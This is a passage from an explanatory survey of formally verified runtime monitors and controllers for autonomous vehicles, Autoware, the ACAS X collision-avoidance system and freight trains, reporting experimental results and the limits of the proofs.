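Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) found in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* that the 2019 controller monitor could also raise alarms during good driving. They tested it on a simulated model racing car, driven by a network that had learned to imitate a conventional steering program. The car stayed close to the centreline of an L-shaped track, but the monitor raised some alarms just after the car had passed a waypoint and others while it was gently correcting a large deviation. Lin and colleagues attribute these alarms to the monitor's simplified model, which leaves out wheel slip and counter-steering.

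A sandbox that acted on every alarm would have often interrupted the network. The team therefore added Flow*, a program that calculates in each cycle an area certain to contain every position the car could reach in a short time, according to its model of the car.

| dL monitor | Short-term prediction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| accepts the action | no collision possible | the network drives |
| rejects the action | no collision possible | the network drives, and the program looks for a safe state to return to |
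| accepts or rejects | collision possible | a fallback controller steers towards the last stored safe state |

On two tracks with unfamiliar curves, the car ran off the road with the network alone but stayed on it with the combined system. In another test, the car avoided all three moving obstacles. Lin and colleagues do not report how many alarms occurred or how much time the car lost.

This arrangement gives up part of the original guarantee, because the car carries out actions that the dL monitor rejects if the prediction shows no danger. The dL proof does not cover those actions. On the narrow reading of Platzer's claim, carrying them out is a safety-relevant control error, although the system allows it on purpose. The prediction covers only a short period, and the fallback is not guaranteed to reach the stored state. The team also left out the plant monitor and assumed that the model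 was accurate, apart from deviations small enough to fit within ε.

### The same model on Autoware

Daisuke Ishii's *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* tests an adapted version of the 2019 model on a complete self-driving package. Ishii had to redo both proofs because the originals relied on proof commands that KeYmaera X no longer offers. He then simulated 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, once with a simple vehicle model and once in AWSIM, a simulator with a physics engine.

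A script divided the recordings into overlapping stretches, each ending when the car reached or passed its first target waypoint. It checked whether the monitor's conditions held throughout each stretch, and whether the car came within 0.2 metres of the waypoint with its speed within 0.8 metres per second of the target speed.

| Result for each stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| The start did not meet the theorem's assumptions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
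| All conditions held and the car hit the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions held and the car missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A condition failed and the car hit the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition failed and the car missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The safety theorem predicts these zeros. If the car stays inside the band, it must be less than ε to one side of the waypoint when it draws level, and the theorem then guarantees that its speed is within the required range. A miss would therefore have meant that the physics was wrong or the monitoring script had a mistake. No miss occurred in more than 2,200 such stretches in the simple simulator or more than 1,500 in AWSIM. Many of the stretches come from the same drive, so these numbers overstate the independent evidence.

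The alarms were more informative than those on the racetrack. When a condition failed, the car later missed its target in 84 per cent of cases in the simple simulator and 90 per cent in AWSIM. A miss is an error in position or speed, not necessarily a collision. When Ishii required greater accuracy by reducing the permitted distance to 5 centimetres, the share of stretches that met every condition and hit the target fell to 63.9 per cent in the simple simulator and 43.7 per cent in AWSIM.

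Seven routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recordings because planning or control failed. Drives tended to fail on bends with a radius under about 5 metres, so the percentages probably leave out some of the hardest driving. The script only analysed finished drives, and we can't infer how the car would have performed with a fallback, since every intervention would have changed what happened next.

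### Proofs about aircraft and freight trains

Researchers have also used dL on much larger machines, but mainly to prove models. For ACAS X, the aircraft collision warning system, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out the situations in which each piece of advice is safe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their first theorem in the form

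(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)∗] no collision

Here "acc" is the pilot's choice of acceleration, and L is the condition that the current advice will remain safe without later correction. The test ?L admits new advice only if it meets L. The real advice tables have no such test, and the earlier comparison showed that their advice sometimes violates a condition of this kind. The theorem therefore applies to ACAS X only in states where its advice passes the test.

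Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) explain in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that researchers did not verify the tables directly because the main table has 29,212,664 regions, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases. A runtime filter would also have less control over an aircraft than over a robot, because ACAS X only advises the pilot. For most advisories, the specification allows the pilot five seconds to respond and assumes a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity.

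The 2016 proof also assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues removed this restriction by treating the encounter as a hybrid game in which both pilots make their own decisions. They proved that the pilot who receives the advice can always avoid a collision if the encounter starts in a safe region and the other aircraft's manoeuvres stay within stated limits. Some limit is needed because no strategy can escape a strictly more manoeuvrable pursuer.

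Kabra and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer about freight train controllers for the US Federal Railroad Administration's model of train motion. The proof covers braking against forces from the track, such as gravity on a slope. For example, a train travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 0.3 metres per second squared on level track needs about 670 metres to stop there, but about 990 metres on a 1 per cent downhill slope. VeriPhy generated a sandbox for an earlier train controller in 2018, but all the experiments in the 2018 paper used the corridor robot.
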